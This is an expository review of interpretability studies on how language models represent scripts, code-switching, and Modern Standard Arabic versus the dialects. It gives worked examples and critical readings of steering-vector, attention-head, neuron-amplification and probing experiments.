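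They measured it in seven languages and found it in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. Arabic appears in only one example, in which Llama-2-13B translated the French *porte* into باب (*bāb*, "door"). The lens showed the English word "door" through most of the upper layers, then "Bab", and then the Arabic letter ب.

Romanised pieces are uncommon. In one Gemma model, at any given layer, they had a probability above 10% in at most 1% of cases for the first token of a word, and in up to about 20% for the last token. The criterion is also generous, because in the middle of a word any fragment of the romanised form counts, even a single letter. A romanised fragment in the lens could mean only that the hidden state encodes the word's sound and that Latin tokens lie closest to it, just as English words can appear in the lens when the state encodes only a concept.

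*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script without translating it. Llama-3.1-8B converted Malayalam words into Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek script. Romanised fragments appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in translation. Because the words were Malayalam, the Arabic result applies to the script, not the language.

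### A direction and a few attention heads for script

Gurgurov and colleagues used Arabic and Hindi in their main experiments. They compared 900 sentences in the native script with the same sentences in Latin letters, using two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse. The sentences were translated and edited, so the romanised Arabic probably differs from the dialect people type in chats.

At each layer, the researchers computed a steering vector from the native-script sentences to the romanised ones and scaled it to length 1. Adding this vector at every layer switched most native-script answers to Latin letters, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the steered Llama-3.1-8B answered a Devanagari question about time management with sensible advice in romanised Hindi. The researchers had another model rate the answers for relevance and coherence, and concluded that steering largely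 preserves the meaning. However, these ratings measure whether an answer suits the question, not whether it means the same as the unsteered answer.

A vector averaged over Hindi and Arabic also changed the script of other languages. Steering towards Latin converted output to Latin script from most of the other scripts tested, including Greek, Cyrillic and Thai. Steering away from Latin sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. Scripts were identified by their characters alone, so the French output may have switched to the Arabic language as well as its script.

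To find the parts of the model that control script, they copied the output of one attention head at a time between runs on the two versions of a sentence. They measured the change in

m = ln(total probability of native-script tokens / total probability of Latin tokens)

If native-script tokens have a total probability of 20% and Latin tokens 70%, m is −1.25. If copying a head changes these to 60% and 30%, m rises to 0.69, so the effect is about 1.9.

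For Hindi in Llama-3.1-8B, five heads in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30 had large effects when copied from Devanagari runs into Latin ones. In the opposite direction, no head stood out. The researchers then copied the five heads' outputs while the model answered 70 new prompts:

| Change of script | Copied for the first token only | Copied for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% switched | 100% |
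| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Five random heads never changed the script. But the model can produce Devanagari without the five strong heads, since only 20% of the Devanagari answers switched to Latin even when the researchers set the ten strongest heads to zero. The position of the heads fits Qian and Scherrer's layer map, in which the base version of the same model settles on a specific target language at about layer 24.

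Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is the model's default, while other scripts depend on a small group of heads. Training data may explain this difference. If most of the training text is in Latin letters, many parts of the model will push its output slightly towards Latin script, and only a strong signal can override them.

The heads found with Arabic overlapped strongly with those found with Hindi and also switched the script of Russian and Greek answers. But patching could change the language along with the script, as when a Marathi story came out in Hindi, written in Latin letters. It is less clear whether the asymmetry holds for Arabic, because the caption of the Arabic figure attributes the concentrated effects to the "native-to-Latin" direction. This contradicts the Hindi result unless the phrase refers to native-script activations copied into Latin runs.

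### Questions that mix two languages

Many Arabic speakers mix Arabic with English or French in one sentence, so the model has to process two languages at once. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* compares two ways of mixing the same question. With Arabic, one version would be "Who wrote كبرياء وتحامل?", an English sentence with an Arabic book title. The other would be an Arabic sentence with the English title, من كتب Pride and Prejudice؟

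The paper measures whether the hidden states of a mixed question lie closer to the fully English version or to the version in the other language:

Anchor Bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

The similarities are cosines corrected for the narrow cone of hidden states and averaged over the upper half of the layers. If a mixed question has a similarity of 0.60 to the English version and 0.35 to the Arabic one, its Anchor Bias is +0.25. These are the averages for ten models and nine languages other than English, with answers scored out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer:

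| Question | Anchor Bias | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| English only | | 14.8 |
| English sentence with foreign words | +0.25 | 11.3 |
| Foreign sentence with English words | −0.32 | 8.7 |
| Foreign language only | | 6.7 |

The hidden states thus lean towards the language that supplies the sentence's grammar. Much of this effect arises because that language usually supplies more of the words too. In two models, the difference in Anchor Bias between the two kinds of mixed question was about 70% smaller, but still present, among questions with nearly equal shares of both languages. A test with Korean separated the effects of words and word order. English words in Korean order scored +0.65 on a scale where pure English is +1, and Korean words in English order scored −0.88. The language of the words therefore determined the sign of the score, and word order affected its size.

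Script also had an effect. Romanising 49 mixed Hindi and English questions moved those with Hindi grammar further towards Hindi, from −1.02 to −3.03, even though they were now in the same alphabet as English.

The researchers also intervened. In the last 30% of the layers, they moved the hidden state h of each foreign token towards the average state c of the English tokens in the same question:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αc

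This raised the answer score of Aya-Expanse-8B on mixed questions from 5.99 to 6.88, while a random direction left the score unchanged. The model had to answer in English, so the gain could have come from pushing it towards English. But in Qwen3.5-9B, scores still rose by about half a point when the answers had to be in Korean or Spanish.

Only one of these experiments includes Arabic. The researchers replaced the English parts of the questions with Arabic and measured Anchor Bias relative to Arabic in Aya-Expanse-8B. The hidden states again leaned towards the language of the grammar, but the difference between the two kinds of question was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for English.

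## How Standard Arabic and the dialects are arranged inside models

Language models often answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when a user writes to them in a dialect. This may be because they process every dialect through MSA, much as English-heavy models might process Arabic through English. Hidden states provide little support for this explanation, but some evidence suggests that closeness to MSA makes a model worse at writing dialect.

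### Models that understand a dialect but answer in MSA

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, measured this behaviour in nine models and the dialects of eight countries. Some of their prompts were in a dialect, and the model was supposed to answer in the same one. Others were in English and asked for an answer in, say, Moroccan Arabic. Two classifiers rated each answer. One estimates how dialectal a text is, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for full dialect, and the other estimates the probability that it comes from a given country. The final score, ADI2, multiplies the two:

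ADI2 = dialectness × P(requested country)

An answer with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 60% probability of being Egyptian scores 0.48, or 48%. An answer in pure MSA scores 0.

Almost all scores on the dialect prompts were below 50%. On the English prompts, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. ADI2 rose and fell almost exactly with dialectness, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that most failed answers were in MSA rather than in the wrong dialect. Part of this correlation is automatic, since dialectness is one of the two factors in ADI2, but they also checked answers by hand and found that the models wrote pure MSA by default.

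When models answer in the wrong variety of Arabic, an inability to write the dialect does not seem to be the main cause. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged that answers from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+ were fluent and fulfilled the request but were mostly in the wrong variety. Answers that were more dialectal were no less fluent. Command-R+ also scored higher when the prompt contained five example exchanges.

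Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training, such as instruction tuning, teaches models to prefer MSA. Their evidence for this comes from one developer, Cohere, whose base models scored higher than the post-trained versions, partly because the base models tended to repeat the prompt. Llama 3.1, by contrast, was among the best models both before and after post-training.

These models date from 2024, but the problem persists. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2026), in *AMIYA Shared Task*, report on a competition to improve dialect writing in small open models. The table compares an unmodified model with the best entry for each dialect, using average ADI2 over answers and translations:

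| | Moroccan | Egyptian | Palestinian | Syrian | Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unmodified | 10.2% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Best entry | 70.1% | 62.9% | 13.3% | 38.9% | 46.4% |

Training can therefore make a model's writing much more dialectal, but a high ADI2 score does not guarantee good text. Human raters gave the entry with the highest Moroccan score only 1.43 out of 5 for fluency. A model can raise its score by repeating the prompt or scattering dialect words through an incoherent answer. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (July 2026) finds that models still do worse in dialects than in MSA, including when asked to write in a specific dialect.

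### The MADAR corpus

Most studies of how models represent the dialects use MADAR, the parallel corpus of travel phrases in MSA and 25 city dialects. Translators produced its 2,000 sentences per city by hand from an English collection. Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, give "How much does the breakfast cost?" as an example:

| Variety | Arabic | Transliteration |
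|---|---|---|
| MSA | كم تكلفة الإفطار؟ | *kam taklifat al-ifṭār?* |
| Egyptian | بكام الفطار؟ | *bikām al-fiṭār?* |
| Levantine | أدي حق الترويقة؟ | *ʾaddi ḥaqq al-tarwīʾa?* |
| Gulf | بكم الريوق؟ | *bikam al-riyūg?* |
| Maghrebi | بقداش فطور الصباح؟ | *bqaddāsh fṭūr aṣ-ṣbāḥ?* |

The sentences are short and conversational, and only a few people translated them into each dialect. A probe that seems to detect the dialect of Tunis may partly be detecting those translators' habits.

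### Testing whether MSA is an internal hub

Sallouh, Popovič and Färber used MADAR to test the hypothesis directly in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* They adapted Shani and Basirat's test for a dominant language, in which the ratio Λ is below 1 when a word fits a competing variety's cloud better than its own variety's cloud.

Sallouh and colleagues ran 400 sentences per variety through BLOOM and mGPT, and 100 per variety through Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ArabianGPT, a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained mostly on Arabic. They also changed the original test by keeping at least 200 PCA directions for BLOOM and mGPT and 100 for the other models, which limits the loss of information that Holmström and colleagues found.

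| Measure | mGPT | BLOOM | With no information about dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability (normalised mutual information) | about 0.1 | about 0.2 | 0 |
| Ratios Λ below 1 | about 30% | about 30% | about 50% |
| Dominance score of each variety | near 0.038 | near 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 14–21% | 19–25% | 3.8% |

The dialects were less separable than distinct languages such as Arabic and French, even though the dialect test kept many more directions, which tends to raise separability. The clouds overlapped most for neighbouring cities, such as Rabat with Fes and Tunis with Sfax.

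The dialects did not merge completely, though. The linear probe classified the hidden state of a single word as one of 26 varieties, and was correct about four to six times as often as chance. No probe could be correct every time, because many words are the same in several dialects. Sallouh and colleagues split the data by word rather than by sentence, so words from one sentence could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised the accuracy somewhat.

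About 30% of the ratios were below 1 in every layer, so on average seven or eight of the 25 other varieties fitted a word better than its own did. This indicates broad mixing, but the share of ratios below 1 is not a good test for a hub. If MSA were the hub, every dialect word might fit the MSA cloud best and its own cloud second. Only one of the 25 other varieties would then fit each dialect word better than its own did, and only about 4% of all ratios would be below 1.

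The dominance score is a better test. MSA would score 0.5 if dialect words gave it an average probability of 0.5, but every variety scored close to 0.038 (1/26), the value for an even split. This is the main evidence against MSA as a hub. The result held when Sallouh and colleagues removed function words, cut up to 60% of each sentence from its start, or varied the number of PCA directions.

The weight this result deserves depends on whether the test would detect a hub if there were one. When Sallouh and colleagues apply the test to distinct languages, the share of ratios below 1 rises sharply in the middle layers, which shows that the test can detect mixing. But it did not find that any of them was dominant either, so nobody has yet shown that the test works on a model known to have a dominant language.

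The test also examines models while they read dialect, but the behaviour to be explained occurs when they start to write. In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, models selected a specific output language fairly late, at the last token of the prompt. A model could therefore read Egyptian Arabic without converting it to MSA and still select MSA for its answer at that last token.

### ArabianGPT and the other models

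None of the three additional models showed strong dominance, but they differed in how separable the dialects were across layers. In Llama-3.1, separability stayed about the same throughout. In Qwen2.5, it dropped sharply in the early layers and partly recovered later. In ArabianGPT, it stayed high until the later layers and then collapsed, while the share of ratios below 1 rose slightly.

Sallouh and colleagues infer that training mostly on Arabic may delay the merging of dialects rather than prevent it. But ArabianGPT is by far the smallest of the three models, so its size could be responsible instead, as could its tokenizer. Larger Arabic models such as ALLaM and Fanar would make a better comparison. Sallouh and colleagues call their findings exploratory because the samples are small and all the sentences are about travel.

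They suggest several other causes for the preference for MSA, without testing them. MSA makes up a disproportionate share of training data, and later training may reward formal answers. Spelling could also contribute. If a model gives the formal أريد (*urīdu*, "I want") a probability of 30%, and the Egyptian forms عايز and عاوز 22% and 18%, the Egyptian word is more likely overall, at 40%. But a model that always picks the most probable token writes أريد.

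### Encoders trained on MSA and on dialects

*From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compares separate encoders similar to BERT, one trained on MSA and ten each trained on a single national dialect.

The hidden states of two models cannot be compared directly, because the 50th number in one has no connection with the 50th in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Holmström and colleagues used to compare languages within a model, avoids this by comparing how each model groups the same sentences.

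If each model gives a sentence only one number, CKA multiplies the two models' numbers for each sentence, adds up the products, squares the total, and divides by the product of the two models' sums of squares. Suppose the MSA model represents two sentences about breakfast and one about a taxi as 1, 1 and −2. If a dialect model represents them as 5, 5 and −10, the scale differs but the grouping is the same, and CKA is 30² / (6 × 150) = 1. If the dialect model instead represents them as 1, −2 and 1, it groups the first breakfast sentence with the taxi sentence, and CKA falls to (−3)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25.

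Khalak and colleagues used CKA to measure how similarly a model trained on MSA and a model trained on dialect represent sentences from MADAR. They tested both models on the dialect sentences, both on the MSA versions, and each on its own variety. Similarity was below 0.8 even when both models read the same sentences, and it was lowest when each read its own variety. Khalak and colleagues conclude that models trained on MSA miss some of what is specific to the dialects.

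The figure of 0.8 is hard to interpret because two models trained separately on MSA would also differ, and the study has only one MSA model, so it offers no such pair to compare. Khalak and colleagues attribute some of the lower similarities to a lack of training data, but this does not fit all their models. DziriBERT, an Algerian model trained on 20 million tokens, was more similar to the MSA model than a Saudi model trained on 45 million was.

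They also trained probes on the encoders to label parts of speech, find names and judge whether a text was positive or negative. On dialect text, the MSA model was competitive at the first two tasks, but most dialect models were better at the third. They attribute this to similar grammar and to names that keep their MSA form, while opinions depend more on dialect idioms and negation. Abdelali and colleagues had also found that models trained only on MSA did worse on dialect tagging.

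The dialect models performed worse on MSA text the farther their dialects were from Yemen, which Khalak and colleagues use as a geographical stand-in for MSA because its dialects are thought to be close to Classical Arabic. The amount of training data is an obvious alternative explanation, since the models closest to Yemen also had the most. The four main dialect models had 2.7 billion tokens for Saudi Arabic, 1.07 billion for Egyptian, 100 million for Moroccan and 20 million for Algerian.

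A model trained on 5.8 billion tokens from many dialects often did worse on Egyptian than a model trained on about a fifth as much text, all of it Egyptian. This suggests that closely related varieties may interfere with each other, though the comparison did not involve MSA.

### Training a model to separate the dialects from MSA

Elshabrawy and colleagues tested whether the dialects' overlap with MSA inside a model makes it worse at writing them. They asked four models to rewrite MSA sentences in the dialect of a given city. All did badly. Jais 30B, the largest and the only one built for Arabic, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In plots of the middle layers, the dialects formed clearer clusters in Aya and Qwen than in Jais and the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

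The other measurements were less clear. In the early and middle layers, a smaller angle between dialect and MSA hidden states went with better rewriting, which suggests that some alignment helps. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the task, the dialects moved away from MSA as the scores rose. But anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with the scores, so Elshabrawy and colleagues then intervened on the separation itself:

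1. Train a linear probe to distinguish MSA from the dialects, using a weighted sum of the hidden states from all layers.
2. Extract from the probe's weights a set of perpendicular directions U that represent MSA. The matrix P = UUᵀ then projects any hidden state onto them. Since the probe has only two classes, there are at most two such directions.
3. Fine-tune the model to rewrite MSA as dialect and dialect as MSA, with an added penalty: loss = ordinary loss + 0.01 × average of ‖hP‖.
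4. Retrain the probe every 500 steps, because the MSA directions move as the model changes.

Suppose there is one MSA direction, (0.6, 0.8), and a hidden state h = (3, 1). The part of h along that direction has length 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which adds a penalty of 0.026 to the loss. If training changes h to (3, −1), the length falls to 1.0 and the penalty falls to 0.01.

The researchers compared the chrF++ scores of this method with those of ordinary fine-tuning:

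| Output | Ordinary fine-tuning | With decoupling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.92 | 21.81 | +4.89 |
| Riyadh | 23.00 | 26.99 | +3.99 |
| Tunis | 17.94 | 17.78 | −0.16 |
| Alexandria | 21.88 | 21.30 | −0.58 |
| Algiers | 23.64 | 21.67 | −1.97 |
| Average of 25 dialects | 20.59 | 22.58 | +1.99 |
| MSA, translated from English | 18.43 | 15.75 | −2.68 |

Most dialects improved. The five cities in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia lost 0.4 points on average, while the other 20 gained 2.6. This fits Elshabrawy and colleagues' suggestion that dialects already far from MSA had less to gain. Cairo gained the most, but only reached the level that Alexandria, another Egyptian city, had reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

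The loss in MSA was larger than the average gain in the dialects. As written, the penalty applies to all hidden states, including those of MSA sentences, so it may directly weaken the signal the model needs to write MSA. Limiting the penalty to dialect tokens might reduce the loss in MSA.

Elshabrawy and colleagues regard the result as causal evidence that dominance by MSA limits dialect writing. It shows that changing the training in this way improves most dialects in a small model. However, an added penalty can improve training for other reasons, so they would also need to penalise randomly chosen directions to show that the MSA directions are responsible. A higher chrF++ score also does not prove that the output is more dialectal, because dialect sentences share many characters with their MSA versions. *AL-QASIDA* found that models asked to translate MSA into dialect often score no better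 than a copy of the MSA sentence.

### How overlap can do harm without dominance

Sallouh and colleagues found no sign that MSA dominates the dialects, while Elshabrawy and colleagues found that reducing MSA's influence helps. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties of a hidden state. The dominance test measures which variety's cloud a state belongs to. The decoupling experiment reduces one component of the state, which can affect the output regardless of which cloud the state is in.

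In this invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, the first associated with MSA and the second with Egyptian. The logit of the formal أريد is 1.5 times the first number, and the logit of the Egyptian عايز equals the second. Decoupling halves the first number.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Logit of أريد | Logit of عايز |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | (1.0, 1.2) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MSA | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0.8 |
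| Egyptian, after decoupling | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| MSA, after decoupling | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the states in the first two rows are the centres of their clouds, the Egyptian state clearly belongs to the Egyptian cloud, and the test shows no dominance. The model still scores the formal word higher because the output step gives more weight to the MSA component. Decoupling corrects the Egyptian answer, but it also reduces the formal word's lead in the MSA sentence from 1.6 to 0.4, which would cause more errors in MSA.

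Real models may not work this way, and neither study examined a model while it was answering a dialect prompt in MSA. Sallouh and colleagues analysed sentences that the models only read, and Elshabrawy and colleagues changed a model's weights for a task that specifies which dialect to write. A more direct test would keep the weights unchanged, remove the MSA component from the model's internal representation at the end of a dialect prompt, and check whether the answer changes to dialect. Elozeiri and colleagues come closer to this test by steering models as the models answer dialect prompts from *AL-QASIDA*.

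## Steering a model towards an Arabic dialect

Elozeiri and colleagues tried to make ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B write in dialect without changing the models' weights, either by amplifying a small set of neurons or by adding a steering vector to the hidden states. Comparing the two methods also helps show whether a model represents a dialect in a few neurons or in a direction spread over many.

### Neurons for the dialects

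The search for neurons used MADAR sentences in MSA and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh. A neuron qualified if its activation probability was in the top 5% for at least one of these seven varieties and its LAPE score, which is low for neurons active in only a few varieties, was in the lowest 1%. This gave between 677 (Riyadh) and 2,026 (Rabat) neurons per dialect in ALLaM, and between 1,970 and 3,604 in Fanar. Each set is less than 1% of the model's neurons.

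Most of these neurons are near the output. The last three of ALLaM's 32 layers contain 69.5% of them, and the last five of Fanar's 42 layers contain 50.6%. Elozeiri and colleagues infer that the neurons affect word choice more than the recognition of spelling. Tang and colleagues had found language neurons near both the input and the output of Llama-2, but the varieties of Arabic share a script and many words, so few early neurons could be specific to one variety.

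The researchers measured the overlap between two sets by intersection over union:

| Average overlap | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| MSA with a dialect | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| One dialect with another | 0.40 | 0.55 |

For two sets of 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 0.40 means 571 shared neurons, and 0.09 means about 165. Neighbouring varieties, such as those of Aleppo and Beirut, share the most neurons.

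The LAPE condition removes every neuron that is equally active on all seven varieties, and these probably include most of the neurons that process Arabic. The low overlap with MSA therefore does not show that MSA and the dialects use mostly different parts of the model. The difference between 0.09 and 0.40 is more informative, because the same condition applies to every pair.

### Making and adding the vector

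Elozeiri and colleagues computed the steering vector as the average difference between the model's hidden states for dialect and MSA sentences. They placed each sentence where the model's own answer would be in a chat, so the vector describes the model's state while it is writing. They had 12,000 sentence pairs for Cairo, Rabat, Beirut and Doha, and 2,000 for Riyadh and Aleppo.

The vector was added at a single layer for the first 30 generated tokens, and the model generated the rest without it, up to 128 tokens. In ALLaM, steering the first 10 to 20 tokens was enough, because the model could then continue from the dialect words it had already generated. Fanar's output became more dialectal the longer the steering lasted, but its Moroccan answers also got worse.

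Steering worked best at layers 19 to 24 in Fanar, while in ALLaM the choice of layer made little difference to the quality ratings. The final experiments used layer 19 or 20 in ALLaM and layer 20 or 23 in Fanar. The researchers used one set of prompts throughout, both to choose the layer and strength for Egyptian and Moroccan and to test the final settings, so the scores for these two dialects are probably somewhat optimistic.

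### Four kinds of output

The main test used 300 dialect prompts per variety from *AL-QASIDA*, many of which ask the model to rephrase a sentence. The test's score, ADI2, multiplies an answer's dialectness by the probability that it comes from the right country.

The researchers compared the two kinds of steering with unsteered output and with a plain instruction to answer entirely in the named dialect. These are the ADI2 scores:

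| Model and dialect | Unsteered | Instruction | Neurons | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.124 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.156 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.383 | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.345 | 0.070 | 0.410 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
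| Fanar, Syrian | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.007 | 0.044 |

The vector raised the score in every row, even when the researchers removed the test prompts taken from MADAR, the source of the vectors. Amplifying neurons helped with Egyptian and Moroccan, but not with Saudi or Syrian. The instruction scored highest in six of the eight rows and nearly tied with the vector in a seventh.

One Egyptian prompt asks ALLaM to rephrase a sentence that begins "Many of us". The unsteered answer opens in MSA with كثير منا يجد نفسه (*kathīr minnā yajid nafsah*, "many of us find themselves"). With the vector, the answer opens with كتير مننا بيسمعوا (*kitīr minnina biyismaʿu*, "many of us hear") and stays in Egyptian. Amplifying neurons instead also produces an answer in dialect, but it uses a Levantine word for "themselves" and then repeats itself.

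The researchers also tried weakening the MSA neurons, but this brought no consistent gain and sometimes made the text less fluent. Elshabrawy and colleagues, however, improved results for most dialects by training a model's hidden states away from an MSA direction. MSA's influence on the output may therefore extend beyond a small set of neurons.

### Weaknesses of ADI2

Many written sentences are equally correct in several countries, and a model's ADI2 score falls when the classifier divides its probability between them. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 66% of one dialect classifier's supposed errors were not errors. They therefore also define macro-ADI2, which adds up the probabilities of all countries in a region. Suppose an answer meant to be Syrian has a dialectness of 0.8, and the classifier gives Syria 50%, Palestine 30% and Jordan 10%. Its ADI2 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40,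 but its macro-ADI2 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For ALLaM's Syrian answers, the vector scores 0.156 on ADI2 and 0.407 on macro-ADI2, while the instruction scores 0.260 and 0.613.

*AL-QASIDA* removes copies of the prompt before scoring, but near-copies can remain and raise the score. When a prompt in Moroccan Arabic asked ALLaM to rephrase a request for a discount, the vector-steered model repeated the request with small spelling changes. The unsteered model did rephrase it, replacing the Moroccan عافاك (*ʿafāk*) with the formal من فضلك (*min faḍlik*, "please").

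Adding the vector in ALLaM's final layers raised ADI2 most steeply but did not improve quality ratings. At high strengths, the Moroccan ratings fell while ADI2 kept rising.

### Ratings by a model and by people

Elozeiri and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and dialect authenticity, with a separate rating for MSA formality. On the average of the first three, the vector scored higher than the instruction for all four dialects in Fanar, but only for Egyptian in ALLaM (4.71 to 4.68). Neuron steering produced 27 statistically significant differences from unsteered output, of which only 7 were improvements.

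Eight Arabic speakers then rated 7,200 outputs on the same scales, with two people rating each output. They did not rate outputs produced with the instruction, so the comparison between the vector and the instruction uses only automatic scores.

The two kinds of rating conflict most for Moroccan in Fanar:

| Fanar, Moroccan | Gemini: unsteered | Gemini: vector | People: unsteered | People: vector |
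|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 1.07 | 3.90 | 1.46 | 3.26 |
| Coherence | 3.89 | 4.07 | 3.70 | 2.53 |
| Fluency | 3.87 | 4.21 | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Average | 2.94 | 4.06 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

Gemini and the annotators both rated the answers as more Moroccan after steering. The annotators also rated them as much less fluent and coherent, while Gemini's ratings for fluency and coherence rose slightly.

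Elozeiri and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on fluency and coherence to how subjective these qualities are, but their figures suggest that Gemini's ratings also contributed. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On fluency, kappa was 0.51 between the two annotators but only 0.14 between Gemini and the annotators. On coherence, the values were 0.51 and 0.28. On authenticity, Gemini agreed with the annotators (0.78) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.76).

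A model that rates dialect may be least reliable when the text is bad. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* found a similar pattern in translations into four dialects, where automatic and human ratings differed more for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of three models, than for GPT-5 and ALLaM-7B. Robinson and colleagues had used human raters in *AL-QASIDA* because they had doubts about automatic judges in dialects.

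Human annotators preferred ALLaM's neuron-steered Egyptian answers to the unsteered ones (4.11 to 3.70), while Gemini preferred the unsteered ones. The annotators saw no gain in authenticity when the vector steered Fanar towards Saudi (1.13, compared with 1.14 without steering), although the paper states that human ratings confirm the gain for all eight combinations of model and dialect.

### Prompts written in MSA

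A dialect prompt already contains dialect words that the model can continue or copy, so Elozeiri and colleagues also tried to get dialect answers to 300 synthetic prompts in MSA. Neuron steering failed, with an ADI2 of zero and the lowest possible authenticity rating. In ALLaM, the vector worked moderately well for Moroccan (an ADI2 of 0.293) and Egyptian (0.215), but reached only 0.046 for Saudi. In Fanar, it reached 0.102 for Moroccan, 0.059 for Egyptian and less than 0.01 for the other dialects.

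The researchers explain the difference by how much of the steering vector the selected neurons can produce. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. All the combinations of these vectors in one layer form a subspace, and coverage is the share of the steering vector's squared length that lies within it:

coverage = ‖part of v inside the subspace‖² / ‖v‖²

If v = (1, 2, 2) and the neurons can only write along the first axis, coverage is 1/9, or 11%. Over all layers, the selected neurons covered between 5% and 21% of the dialect direction. But any set of neurons covers some of it by chance, so the researchers also drew 1,000 random sets of the same size from the same layers:

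| Dialect of | ALLaM: selected | ALLaM: random | Fanar: selected | Fanar: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 20.6% | 11.5% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Beirut | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Aleppo | 12.1% | 9.2% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Doha | 11.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Rabat | 19.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| Riyadh | 9.2% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

In Fanar, the selected neurons did better than chance for every dialect. In ALLaM, the difference was statistically significant only for Cairo and Beirut.

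Low coverage could reasonably explain why neuron steering is weak, but it does not fit every result. ALLaM's neurons for Rabat had no more coverage than random neurons, yet amplifying them raised Moroccan ADI2 almost as much as the vector did. Coverage also measures the best possible combination of the neurons, while steering multiplies them all by the same factor.

Neuron steering may fail with MSA prompts simply because it multiplies activations, and a dialect neuron is probably almost inactive when the model is about to write MSA. Multiplying an activation near 0 by 4 leaves it near 0, while adding a vector changes the hidden state regardless of its current value. Tang and colleagues instead set language neurons to their average activation for the target language, which made Llama-2 answer in Indonesian rather than English. Doing the same with ALLaM's dialect neurons would show whether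 neuron steering fails because of coverage or multiplication.

### Late neurons and middle-layer vectors

The neurons are concentrated in ALLaM's last three layers, but the vector works well at layer 20. These results could reflect different stages of one process. A vector added at layer 20 passes through 11 more layers, which can turn a general shift towards Egyptian into particular words. The neurons in layers 29 to 31 may complete that conversion. Qian and Scherrer's patching results fit this order, since the specific target language becomes fixed at around layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers.

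If this account is right, adding the Egyptian vector at layer 20 should make the Egyptian neurons in the last layers more active, and switching those neurons off should weaken the vector's effect. If the effect stayed the same, the vector would be changing the output in some other way. Elozeiri and colleagues compare the directions of the neurons and the vectors, but this comparison cannot show whether the vectors act through the neurons.

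### Why an instruction often scores higher

An instruction stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it at every token, while the vector that Elozeiri and colleagues used acts on only the first 30. An instruction's effect can also vary from token to token, whereas the vector has the same strength at every token it steers. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the hidden states. The instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

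Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a version of steering that adjusts its strength to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

In the Egyptian sentence عايز أقرا الكتاب (*ʿāyiz aʾra l-kitāb*, "I want to read the book"), the first word differs from MSA, but "the book" is written the same way. Suppose w·h + b is 1.5 before the first word and −0.4 before the last. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the model is steered strongly towards Egyptian at the first word and not at all at the last. A constant vector would steer equally at both and could disturb a word that was already right. The adjustable version did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them, but none of the three tested Arabic dialects.

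How well prompting compares with steering also depends on the task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering scored slightly higher than prompting at giving a model personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). The paper suggests that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but has trouble supplying knowledge. For ALLaM, Egyptian may be closer to the first case, since the model often writes it without steering, and Saudi may be closer to the second.

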